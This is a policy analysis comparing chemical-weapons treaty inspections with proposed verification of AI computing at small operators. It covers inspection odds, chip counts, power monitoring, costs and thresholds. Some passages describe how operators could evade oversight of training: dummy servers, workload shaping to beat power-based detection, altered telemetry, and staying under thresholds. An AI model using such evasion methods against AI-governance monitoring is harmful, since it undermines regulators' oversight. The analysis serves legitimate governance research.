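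The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) found that a plant's score has little or no effect on whether it is chosen within its pool. Plants scoring below 10 made up 14% of the candidates in Pool A for 2022 but 25% of those chosen. The OPCW contradicts itself in the report, stating in the findings that the method picked relatively more low-scoring plants and in the conclusions that it picked relatively fewer. The Pool A figures fit the findings, while the large share of visits to high-relevance plants worldwide fits the conclusions. Either way, the formula only partly protects small plants.

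The annual limit protects small plants more in countries with a large chemical industry. The United States can receive at most 20 inspections a year at Schedule 3 and OCPF sites combined, with no more than two at any one site. India has the same limit, and its National Authority reports 20 such inspections in both 2014 and 2017 and no more than 20 in any year since 2011. In a country with 1,000 inspectable sites and a limit of 20, a plant's average chance of inspection would be at most 2% a year, half the world average in 2015.

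China, which has the world's largest chemical industry, received its 500th industry inspection of any kind in 2024, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. That is an average of fewer than 20 a year since the treaty took effect.

The limit will matter more as the OPCW works through its list. By the 2022 selection, three-quarters of the 79 countries with inspectable sites had few or no unvisited plants left, and the OPCW expected that within a few years only four or five countries would have many. The unvisited plants will therefore be concentrated in the countries where the limit restricts inspections most. An AI treaty that copied the limit would have a similar effect in the United States and China, which are likely to have the most clusters.

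### The odds of a visit

In 2015, the OPCW carried out 169 inspections across 4,278 sites, so an average plant had a 3.95% chance of being inspected. If each year's draw were independent and the numbers stayed the same, its chance of at least one inspection in ten years would be 1 − (1 − 0.0395)^10, or about 33%. The draws are not independent, however, because a plant that has just been inspected moves to Pool D, which receives only a fifth of the inspections. The OPCW changed the method in 2019 to make quick repeats even rarer.

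High-relevance plants are also more likely to be inspected. If the average chance of inspection is 4% a year, a high-relevance plant has about a 7% chance under the pattern planned for 2022, and any other plant has about a 3% chance.

The number of visits has fallen since 2015. The OPCW planned 169 OCPF inspections for 2020 and 162 for 2021, but many of these probably did not happen on schedule because of the pandemic. India received 19 OCPF inspections in 2019, five in 2020 and none in 2021. The OPCW's 2022 budget covered 110. The total was back up to 137 in 2024, within a target of 200 industry inspections of all types, according to OPCW (2025). The target for 2025 was also 200, down from 241 in 2015. If the number of OCPF sites has not changed much, 137 visits a year give each site an average 3.2% chance of inspection in a year and 28% over ten years.

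British plants have had somewhat better odds. Britain had about 69 bulk organic producers in an average year between 2023 and 2025, and inspectors made 13 visits to them over that period. Each organisation therefore had roughly a 6% chance of a visit per year, though some may own several sites.

In 2024 the average OCPF inspection took just over eight inspector-days, and the average Schedule 2 inspection took 18. To cover 95% of the world's AI computing power, inspectors might have to deal with nearly 350 firms if the remaining owners are small. Visiting each firm once a year, at the OCPF rate, would take about 2,900 inspector-days, 31% more than the OPCW spent on its whole industry programme in 2024. A lottery at the 2015 odds would mean only about 14 visits a year. The workload alone would probably lead an AI regime to adopt a lottery for its smaller sites, whether or not such low odds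 would deter cheating.

### The American dispute of 1996 and 1997

The clearest evidence of how small companies reacted to the prospect of chemical inspections comes from the US Senate's debate on ratifying the treaty. In September 1996, shortly before an expected vote, Spring (1996) warned in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, written for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, that the reporting and inspection rules might reach more than 7,700 American production facilities. He put the direct cost at up to $200 million a year, or about $26,000 per facility, and the indirect costs at possibly billions. The Senate postponed the vote until the following spring.

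At a hearing in April 1997, Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, made the effect on small businesses his main argument against ratification. The Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the treaty, but it had only 191 member companies. Helms said that the rules would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000, and that many of them had never heard of the treaty.

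He also quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had argued that big companies get along well with big government because they have the staff to deal with officials, and that this ability keeps smaller competitors out of the market. Paperwork alone could give large firms an advantage, however few small firms inspectors visited.

In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Joe Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that he expected the rules to cover 11 Schedule 1 facilities, fewer than 35 in Schedule 2, about 100 in Schedule 3 and up to 1,800 producers of ordinary organic chemicals. About 90% of them would only have to fill in a short form. A senator from Massachusetts, speaking in the full Senate on 23 April, estimated that 200 facilities were likely to be inspected.

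The two sides differed partly because they counted different things. Biden used "companies" and "facilities" interchangeably, although one company may own several sites. His total also assumed that the exemptions for refineries, polymer makers and others would hold, although member states had not yet approved some of them.

The large producers supported the treaty for commercial reasons. Countries that joined would restrict trade in some chemicals with those that stayed out, a penalty that American negotiators had insisted on. The chief executives of 53 chemical companies warned in a letter that rejection could cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars in foreign sales, according to the Congressional Record (1997). One estimate in the Senate debate was $600 million a year. These companies had also helped to write the inspection rules and design the declaration form.

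The position of the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association (SOCMA) is more informative about smaller firms. Many of its members were small or medium-sized makers of speciality chemicals, whose plants were likely to fall into the OCPF category. A supporter of the treaty told the Senate that SOCMA had also asked it to approve the treaty (Congressional Record, 1997). This is only indirect evidence of what its members thought, since an association can take a position that some of them dislike. Helms expected one of his witnesses to report unease even among members of the larger association. Senator James Inhofe, an opponent, accepted that the big companies were in favour but suggested that strict rules might suit them at the expense of about 4,000 small chemical firms.

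The National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), the main lobby for American small companies, was worried about the treaty's reporting rules in September 1996. By February 1997 its vice president for federal affairs, Dan Danner, was telling the Wall Street Journal, "It is now our belief our members are not going to be impacted." He added that opponents who described the NFIB as hostile to the treaty were completely wrong, and in a March letter he wrote that its concerns had been answered. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, with conditions that included requiring a search warrant if a company refused an inspection.

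The NFIB had concluded that its members would not be covered, not that small firms should be inspected. The episode therefore suggests only that a high threshold would probably quieten most small AI operators below it, provided they understood early on that it excluded them. For operators just above the threshold, SOCMA's support is the better precedent, but its members also stood to lose export business if the treaty failed. Neoclouds face no similar loss because there is no AI treaty, so their trade groups would have less reason to follow SOCMA's example.

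Later records offer only a weak test of the warnings about cost and competition. American rules require every inspected facility to report the inspection's cost within 90 days, so the government can compare actual costs with the 1996 estimate. In Britain, the number of organisations declaring bulk organic production fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025. If Rumsfeld was right, the number would be expected to fall, but closures, mergers and foreign competition would also reduce it. The treaty is unlikely to be the main cause for a firm that files one form a year and sees an inspector about once in 16 years.

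### Late, missing and wrong declarations

The OPCW's public figures on late declarations count countries, because governments file for their firms. For activity in 2023, 88 countries had something to declare and 68, or 77%, met the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). Ten of the late countries filed within 30 days and ten took longer. The OPCW also contacted eight countries that had declared activity for 2022 but sent nothing for 2023. Tonga had still not made its first declaration under the industry rules.

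The 77% may be too high, because the OPCW counts a country as on time if it submits any one part of its declaration by the deadline. The following year was similar, with 69 countries on time and 21 late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 66 countries had filed for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026.

Poverty alone does not explain the delays. Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and Singapore missed the deadline for 2024 by up to 16 days, and Kuwait was almost a year late. The number of late countries fell from 48 for 2003 to eight for 2018, then jumped to 28 for 2019, whose declarations were due in the first weeks of the pandemic. The number has not returned to the 2018 level, despite annual reminders and training for national officials.

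Small firms can file on time if their government organises the process well. Britain met every OPCW deadline in 2025 using information collected from about 350 organisations through an online database. Under an AI regime that relied on national declarations, punctuality would probably also vary between governments. A university cluster might appear late on the international record because its ministry was slow, even if the university had filed months earlier.

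The OPCW checks declarations for errors before it selects plants to inspect, and it asks governments to clarify doubtful entries. After an inspection in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security sends the company a letter listing what it must still do, such as amend its declaration. Neither process catches a firm that never files. The OPCW does not count such a firm as late, and its plant never enters the pools from which plants are chosen for inspection. Declarations can therefore arrive on time even if many plants are undeclared, and small plants would be the easiest to overlook.

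### Sites that nobody declares

The treaty allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, but no state had used one by 2016 and none requested one in 2024. The OPCW still trains for these visits, which can last up to 84 hours under the American rules, and it reported to member governments on its preparations in July 2025 (*Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025).

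Governments may have made no requests because they found no case strong enough, settled their suspicions privately or wanted to avoid the diplomatic cost of an accusation. Each explanation would have different implications for an AI regime, and the record does not show which is right. It also does not show how a small company would behave if foreign inspectors arrived at 12 hours' notice.

Opponents of ratification raised the problem of small sites from the start. Spring cited testimony by James Woolsey, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency, who told senators he did not have high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones.

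The best-known case of small-scale production is that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that made sarin at its compound near Mount Fuji. Its members killed people with the gas in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The treaty did not enter into force until April 1997, so the case was not a failure of its inspectors.

Routine inspections would have been of little use against the group anyway. The OPCW's lottery selects only from plants that their owners have reported, so it cannot pick a secret laboratory, and the group had every reason to keep its production secret. In Japan, the police searched the compound two days after the subway attack.

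## What an inspection would require of a small operator

Nobody has written a manual for inspecting an AI data centre, but researchers have described most of what one would contain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras. Two of the fullest accounts are *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Both assume that the likely cheats are governments determined to hide what they do, so their measures are stricter than a small company would normally call for. The 2025 scheme applies only to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exempt a firm with a few hundred GPUs but could cover a neocloud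 with 5,000.

In an inspection pieced together from this work, the operator would declare its site and chips. Inspectors would then count the chips, install cameras and meters, check records of large workloads, and interview staff.

### Declaring the site and its chips

Scher and Thiergart would have each country report where its AI chips are and keep a registry of who owns them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists the documents an operator would send before an inspection of a single site: an inventory with serial numbers, a floor plan or rack map, shipping and receiving logs, a statement of what the chips are for, and the names and credentials of everyone who will meet the inspectors. American export rules currently require only data centres in a special pre-approval programme to keep an inventory log.

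A neocloud that owns its GPUs could probably assemble these papers in days, because it cannot bill for servers or repair them without knowing which ones it has. A former miner that only leases out a hall could supply the floor plan, the lease and the electricity bills, but no serial numbers. A university would have purchase records, though several departments and grants may have paid for different racks. A small laboratory that rents its computing has only contracts and invoices. One that owns a cluster faces the same paperwork as the neocloud, usually with fewer people to do it.

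### Counting the chips

Inspectors would check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the declaration. Avellar and Grunewald also want them to test that the machines work and examine the labels for tampering, because of a 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers stood in for the missing machines during an inspection, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

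The size of the sample depends on what the inspectors want to catch. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip when 1% are missing, they would have to check about 260 chips in a cluster of 1,000 and about 300 in a cluster of 80,000. The small operator would have about a quarter of its chips checked, and the large one less than half a percent. For the same chance of detecting a loss of 100 chips, whatever the size of the site, inspectors would need to check about 30 chips at the small site and about 2,400 at the large one. The second aim suits a regime worried about secret training, since ten missing chips could do little.

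A landlord may be unable to help with the count. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that tenants who install their own hardware can effectively lock a former miner out of its building. Only the tenant could then open the racks for inspectors.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a check that needs no visit. Officials would pick a chip by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy or trade office. They expect little disruption, because data centres already swap out faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs. For a provider with 1,000 GPUs that is four or five swaps a year, so one request a month would more than triple the number of swaps.

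### Cameras, seals and power meters

An inspector's count of chips is accurate only on the day it is made. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), physical inspection is ready to use now but takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Scher and Thiergart would therefore have inspectors put tamper-evident seals on the hardware and point their own cameras at the chips, to show whether anyone removes, adds or alters them. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go further by requiring continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

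Permanent cameras demand more of an operator than the occasional one-day visit to a bulk chemical plant, though data centres already have cameras. A neocloud would have to explain the new cameras to customers who pay for privacy. A university might readily accept them in a locked machine room but find them very hard to accept in a laboratory where students work beside the servers.

A power meter is less intrusive, and a landlord could supply its readings without asking the tenant for access. Training draws power in a regular rhythm as the chips work through each round of calculation together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm in the power use of a whole facility. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs at sites that claimed to run only finished models, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The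 method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

Of eight ways tested to hide a training run, only drastically varying the amount of work in each round succeeded. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, hiding also required 93% to 267% more computing for the same result. No one has yet shown that the method does as well in a working data centre. It also detects training of any kind, so it would reveal little at a university or laboratory that trains models openly every day.

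### What a provider's records can show

To check workloads, inspectors would first add up how much computing each customer used. Avellar and Grunewald would have cloud providers report this twice a year from their allocation logs and billing records, using a simple formula:

Operations = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed used × seconds in use × number of chips

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. A thousand of them running at 40% of that speed for 30 days would perform about 10^24 operations. One customer would need all thousand for almost ten months to reach 10^25, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A provider with a thousand H100s could show from its bills alone that nobody had trained such a model on its machines in a six-month reporting period. A customer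 could still spread a run over several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

Larger providers would have to say what their customers were doing. The table below follows the categories in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024), which draws on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with large and small cloud companies. The bare-metal column is an inference from how such rentals work.

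| Information | Cloud providers in general | Bare-metal provider | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Collect it | Collects it | Yes, much of it |
| Servers rented and hours used | Collect it | Collects it | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Collect it | Can measure it from outside the server | Partly, with some loss of speed |
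| GPU and memory activity inside a server | Some collect it | Needs the customer's cooperation | Partly, with some loss of speed |
| Code, data and model | Cannot normally see it | Cannot see it | Already hidden |

Readings from inside the server can show what kind of work is under way. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a classifier can use a GPU's power draw, temperature, utilisation and memory use to tell whether it is training a model, without access to the model or the data. But on a bare-metal server, the customer controls the software that reports these readings and could withhold or alter them.

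Cloud providers differ in how much they can see of what their customers do. According to Nanos and colleagues, CoreWeave and Oracle put networking, storage and security on separate processors inside their bare-metal servers, which leaves them some control over the machine. Nebius and Crusoe rent out virtual machines, which run on top of the provider's own software. Former cryptocurrency miners that buy GPUs tend to sell plain bare-metal clusters in bulk and compete on price, so they would probably have the least to show an inspector.

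### Customer confidentiality

Customers choose rented computing partly because the provider cannot read their code or data. For business customers, contracts are likely to be a bigger obstacle to inspection than privacy law, which mainly protects individuals, as Heim and colleagues point out. A neocloud would need a clause in each contract letting inspectors see the customer's records. CoreWeave might be able to insist on this clause, but a provider with two or three large customers might lose one by asking for it.

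A cloud provider could adapt the managed access used at chemical plants by hiding customers' names and showing inspectors only how much computing each customer used. That would be enough when the amounts are small. When an amount is large, the inspector would need to know exactly what the customer ran, so the provider would have to disclose it.

Confidential computing, in which chips protect data while processing it and can prove to an outsider which program ran, might eventually help. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), monitoring what customers do on rented hardware may need further advances in the technique, and even then it is doubtful that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

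Scher and Thiergart offer two other ways to check a large workload. Inspectors could rerun part of it in a data centre that all sides trust, but that requires access to the customer's code, and securing such a centre could take years. They could also limit the data that flows between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that the groups can run models for users but cannot train a large one together. This protects the customer's code, but a neocloud that mainly rents out training clusters would lose that business.

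### A university cluster with hundreds of users

A university cluster often has better records than a bare-metal provider. Users submit jobs through scheduling software, most commonly Slurm, which can store who ran what, on how many machines and for how long. The university also runs the operating system, so its staff can usually examine a job.

The number and variety of jobs make an inspection difficult. A neocloud might have to explain ten customers' work, whereas a university might have to explain the work of 500 people who each use a few GPUs for a few hours. Heim and colleagues describe a classifier, trained on more than 3,000 jobs recorded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that identified the type of AI workload correctly 95% of the time. They warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator. At that rate, a university running 1,000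 jobs a week would have to explain about 50 wrong labels.

Inspectors could ignore most jobs because they are small. A sensible rule would make the university declare its largest projects by name and everything else as a total, which is how Britain treats small quantities of scheduled chemicals. Privacy would need more care than at a neocloud, because the users are individuals and some of the data may come from patients or industrial partners. The head of computing could answer questions about the machines, but only the professor in charge of a project could explain the purpose of a training run.

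### Interviewing the staff

Interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues count them, along with protection for whistleblowers, among the measures closest to ready. They work less well when few people know about a violation or when those people lie well. Small firms are therefore harder to check, because four loyal colleagues can keep a secret more easily than 400 employees can. If a firm has only six engineers, one who talks to inspectors will also be easy to identify.

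Staff at a former cryptocurrency miner could describe deliveries, power use and visitors, but probably not what the tenant's machines were computing. At a university, hundreds of people could report something odd, though students on visas may be reluctant to speak to a foreign official. A small laboratory's researchers would know the most, since the people who start the training runs often bought the chips too.

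### Who answers when three firms share a site

One firm may own the building, another the chips, and a third may run the work. Scher and Thiergart use the term "data center operator" for whoever is responsible for the site and leave the institutional details to others. A workable rule could follow what each party can prove:

- The building's owner would answer for the address, the power use and access to the site.
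- The chips' owner would answer for the inventory, the hours each customer used and the customers' identities, which Washington's proposed know-your-customer rule would also cover.
- The firm running the work would answer for its purpose and size.

Dividing responsibility like this lets each party blame the others when something is missing. One firm should therefore file the declaration and receive the inspectors. The chips' owner seems the best choice, because it normally has contracts with both of the others. However, a bare-metal provider would be signing for work it cannot see. The owner should be liable for a false inventory, but for a customer's lie only if it ignored obvious warning signs. Under American export law, chip sellers are similarly not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew of it, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out.

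Resellers would also complicate inspections. When Nanos and colleagues tested smaller providers, they found that several machines had internet addresses belonging to Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. If a reseller declared these machines as its own, inspectors would count them twice, and an inspector who visited its office would find no servers.

### How ready the small providers are

The best public evidence is the SemiAnalysis rating. Nanos and colleagues tracked 209 GPU clouds in 2025, rated 84 that they say cover 95% of the market by volume, and gave 37 of them a medal, from bronze to platinum. At least four of the 37 were hyperscalers. The 47 without a medal failed a basic requirement or had nothing the testers could try. The ratings are for customers and also reflect price, speed and support, so a low rating is only weak evidence that a firm would fail an inspection.

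Some criteria are directly relevant. To earn a medal, a provider must have an outside auditor's report on its security, such as SOC 2 Type I or ISO 27001. A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of a company's controls on a given date, and ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A firm that holds either has already written down its procedures, named people responsible for them and had an outside auditor check them. Neither covers the number of GPUs on site or what customers do with them.

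A known flaw let the testers break out of their workspace and take control of the underlying server at more than a dozen providers. At many others, faulty network settings let them see machines outside the small cluster assigned to them. Inspectors should be wary of usage logs from providers with the first flaw, because a customer who can take over a server may also be able to change its records.

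Some providers installed Slurm for the first time about a week before handing over a cluster for testing, and others hurried to fix security holes the testers had pointed out. This suggests that small providers can prepare quickly for an outside examiner when a good rating would bring them customers. An inspection would offer no such reward unless customers began to ask for a clean report.

### What it would cost

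Avellar and Grunewald judged the costs of their methods only in general terms. A simple formula shows how the burden changes with size:

Burden = (F + c × N) ÷ (N × p × u × 8,760)

F is the fixed yearly cost of compliance, c is the yearly compliance cost per GPU, N is the number of GPUs, p is the price per GPU-hour, and u is the share of hours rented out. There are 8,760 hours in a year. The per-GPU cost is the same share of revenue for firms of any size, so only the fixed cost puts small firms at a disadvantage.

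As an illustration, assume a fixed cost of $1 million a year, a price of $3 per GPU-hour, 70% use and no cost per GPU. Each GPU then brings in about $18,400 a year.

| GPUs | Yearly revenue | Fixed cost as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | $13.8 million | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | $18.4 million | 5.4% |
| 5,000 | $92 million | 1.1% |
| 24,000 | $442 million | 0.2% |
| 80,000 | $1.5 billion | under 0.1% |

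A $1 million inspection cost would take more than half the profit of a firm with 1,000 GPUs and a 10% profit margin. If the rental price fell to $2 per GPU-hour, the cost would rise to 8.2% of the firm's revenue. A university has no comparable revenue, but 200 GPUs would earn about $3.7 million a year at commercial prices, and the inspection cost would be 27% of that.

The $1 million is an assumption, enough for about four specialists at $250,000 each including overheads. The 1996 estimate for the chemical treaty was about $26,000 per facility, or very roughly $55,000 in today's money. At that fixed cost, the 1,000-GPU firm would pay 0.3% of its revenue. The estimate came from an opponent of the treaty, who had no reason to understate it, but it is an average that includes thousands of plants that would mostly have filled in forms. The reports that American chemical companies must file on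 the cost of each inspection would be a better basis than either number. A small operator could probably manage a yearly declaration and an occasional visit. Permanent monitoring, with staff on call to deal with cameras, seals and customers' objections, could push the cost much closer to $1 million.

### Whether the gap can be narrowed

Simpler duties for small firms would help most. If a provider with 1,000 GPUs only had to file a declaration, keep its billing records and accept a rare visit, its costs would be close to the chemical figure. Avellar and Grunewald also describe a video walkthrough, in which an employee carries a camera through the building and follows an auditor's unpredictable instructions. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as less effective than a visit, but inspectors don't have to travel.

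The objection to lighter rules for small sites is that the sites can work together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, and conclude that a treaty aimed at governments may have to monitor even fairly small sites. They consider domestic rules easier to verify, because companies are generally less able and less willing to cheat than states. Lighter duties are therefore reasonable in a national regime but riskier in a treaty between rivals.

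Shared auditors could spread the fixed cost. If ten firms shared a $1 million compliance team, each would pay $100,000, or about 0.5% of revenue for a firm with 1,000 GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government accredit private auditors for chip exports, but no such system exists yet. Shared auditors would see the records of competing firms, so customers would have to trust the auditors as well as the provider.

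Chip makers could take on some of the work. Nvidia is developing a way to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal from a known server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that such a system would cost under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. It would spare small operators part of the inventory check, but it would not show what the chips were doing.

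A narrow public subsidy would be affordable. Paying 100 small operators $1 million a year each would cost $100 million a year, more than a fifth of the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2027. Scher and Thiergart suggest using tax breaks or cheap infrastructure to persuade universities and startups to move their chips into large data centres. A group with 200 GPUs in a hall of 20,000 might then pay only 1% of the site's fixed cost, or $10,000 a year. But the host would decide when inspectors come in and when the machines shut down for them.

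## Staying below the threshold or undeclared

A small operator can stay off an inspector's list in three ways. The law may exempt it, it may deliberately stay below the size at which it must declare, or it may have enough chips to be covered but leave them undeclared, sometimes by moving them to a country outside the regime.

### Exempt, deliberately small or undeclared

An exempt operator is not evading the rules it is exempt from. New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, exempts the Empire AI consortium and accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Lobbying for such an exemption is open resistance to the rules rather than evasion.

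A threshold gives firms near it a reason to stop growing. Suppose the line is 750 GPUs, compliance costs $1 million a year, and each GPU brings in $18,400 a year in revenue, of which 10%, or $1,840, is profit. A firm that grows just past 750 GPUs loses $1 million a year in profit. It would need about 540 more GPUs, or roughly 1,300 in all, to earn what it earned just below the line. If compliance cost $55,000 a year, about 30 more GPUs would be enough. Expensive compliance would therefore probably leave many firms just under the threshold and few just above it, but firms would hardly change their plans if the cost were low.

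Some firms might split themselves up instead. Illinois guards against this in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which adds together the revenue of all companies under common control. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts every AI chip in the same building or working together over a network, so dividing the ownership would not help. It also forbids member states from breaking up or reassigning clusters to escape registration. Counting by building would affect former crypto miners that act as landlords. If ten tenants each had eight H100s, each would be under the draft's limit of 16, but the hall would hold 80 and count as a covered cluster.

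Some operators could move abroad more easily than others. A landlord cannot move its main assets, a building and a grid connection. A neocloud could ship its GPUs, but it would have to find power and space for them elsewhere. Its customers could leave much more easily, by renting from a provider in another country. The draft treaty would require member states to refuse most sales of AI chips to countries that stay out, so a haven would depend on the chips it already had or could smuggle in. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks diplomatic or economic pressure might manage a few such countries, but that the whole regime would become unworkable if they held enough untracked hardware.

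### Which operators each threshold would catch

The laws adopted so far regulate model developers, not chip owners. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A well-funded small laboratory could afford that much computing, which would cost about $21 million to rent at $3 per GPU-hour if H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed.

California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, or about $210 million of rented computing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that California's law covers whoever "trained or initiated the training" of such a model. New York adopted the same definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A neocloud that only rents out the machines is therefore not the developer under either law, even if the whole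 training run happens in its building.

The heavier duties in all three states apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In Illinois, these large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed version of the Illinois bill, which came before final passage, would require smaller developers above 10^26 FLOP to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Few small laboratories will face even these lighter duties, because a firm with modest revenue would need a great deal of investors' money to reach 10^26 FLOP.

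A federal bill introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would narrow the group further. It would require independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Licensed assessors would review the largest of them under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026). PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, defines a large developer under the bill as one with a model above 10^26 FLOP, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The spending test alone would exclude nearly every small laboratory.

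The United States once had a reporting threshold for owners of chips. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required cloud providers to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second (about 100,000 H100s) and were connected by fast networks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the order showed that governments can administer such reporting, though nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if providers wanted to mislead. The European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on self-reported figures from companies.

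Researchers have proposed lower thresholds. Baker and colleagues chose a scope of thousands of AI chips for several months, which is close to the European threshold. Five thousand H100s running for three months at 40% of peak speed would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. The draft treaty's thresholds are much lower. Owners would have to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100-equivalents cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and larger runs would be illegal.

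The last four columns of the table are inferences from the sizes of the operators in each group.

| Rule | Threshold | Neoclouds | Former miners | Universities | Smaller laboratories and open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Only if they train models | Only if they train models | Hardly any | A few of the best funded |
| California, New York, Illinois | Model above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Only if they train models | Only if they train models | None in practice; New York exempts academic research | Almost none |
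| Federal bill | 10^26 FLOP, over $50 million revenue, at least $1 billion AI spending | None | None | None | Almost none |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Cluster of about 100,000 H100s | The largest | Hosts of the largest clusters, at most | None | None |
| Planned US export rule | Data centre abroad above about 750 H100s | Many of those abroad | Those renting out GPUs abroad | Possibly the larger clusters abroad | Few, unless they run data centres |
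| Baker and colleagues' scope | Thousands of chips for several months | Medium and large | Those renting out GPUs on a large scale | A few national machines | Those training on thousands of chips |
| Draft halt treaty | More than 16 H100-equivalents; runs above 10^22 FLOP | Nearly all | Nearly all, including landlords | Well-funded laboratories and above | Most that train their own models |

Very few small operators come under any AI law adopted so far. The draft treaty's threshold for training is 10^22 FLOP, 10,000 times lower than the 10^26 FLOP in those laws.

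### The trade-off between high and low thresholds

A high threshold keeps the work manageable, because an inspectorate could know every developer above it by name. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to the *Summary* of the draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the treaty. The draft puts the number above 10^24 FLOP at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025.

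A fixed legal threshold is a problem because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. The reduction is somewhere between 3- and 60-fold a year, according to the estimates Barnett collects. The computing needed to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall to 10^24 in just over four years at the slow end, or about 14 months at the fast end. A thousand H100s could then train such a model in a month, which would put the ability of today's largest models within reach of a small neocloud's customers.

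Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to watch the most advanced developers, it should rise, because the computing used for the largest models has doubled about every six months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP on these grounds. The regime can then leave small operators alone permanently. If the purpose is to catch every model able to do a particular kind of harm, the threshold should fall as methods improve. The regime will then reach more small operators every year, and regulators should tell them so at the start.

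A low threshold adds many sites but very little computing power. Suppose 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, sat in clusters averaging 40 each. Inspectors would have to register 5,000 sites, more than all the ordinary organic-chemical plants open to routine inspection in 2015. The true distribution is unknown, but in any plausible one most sites are small and the large sites hold most of the chips.

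The treaty's drafters expect the smallest clusters to take longest to find. Under their schedule, governments would locate every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Clusters of 16 to 100 would take two years. Sites below 1,000 would also have to move their chips into larger monitored facilities, though the owners could keep using them remotely. The drafters do not consider this very onerous, since cloud customers already work remotely. That is fair for a university laboratory, which would lose a machine room and keep its computing. But a neocloud with 750 GPUs would become a tenant in another company's building, and a company that rents space to small clusters could lose its tenants.

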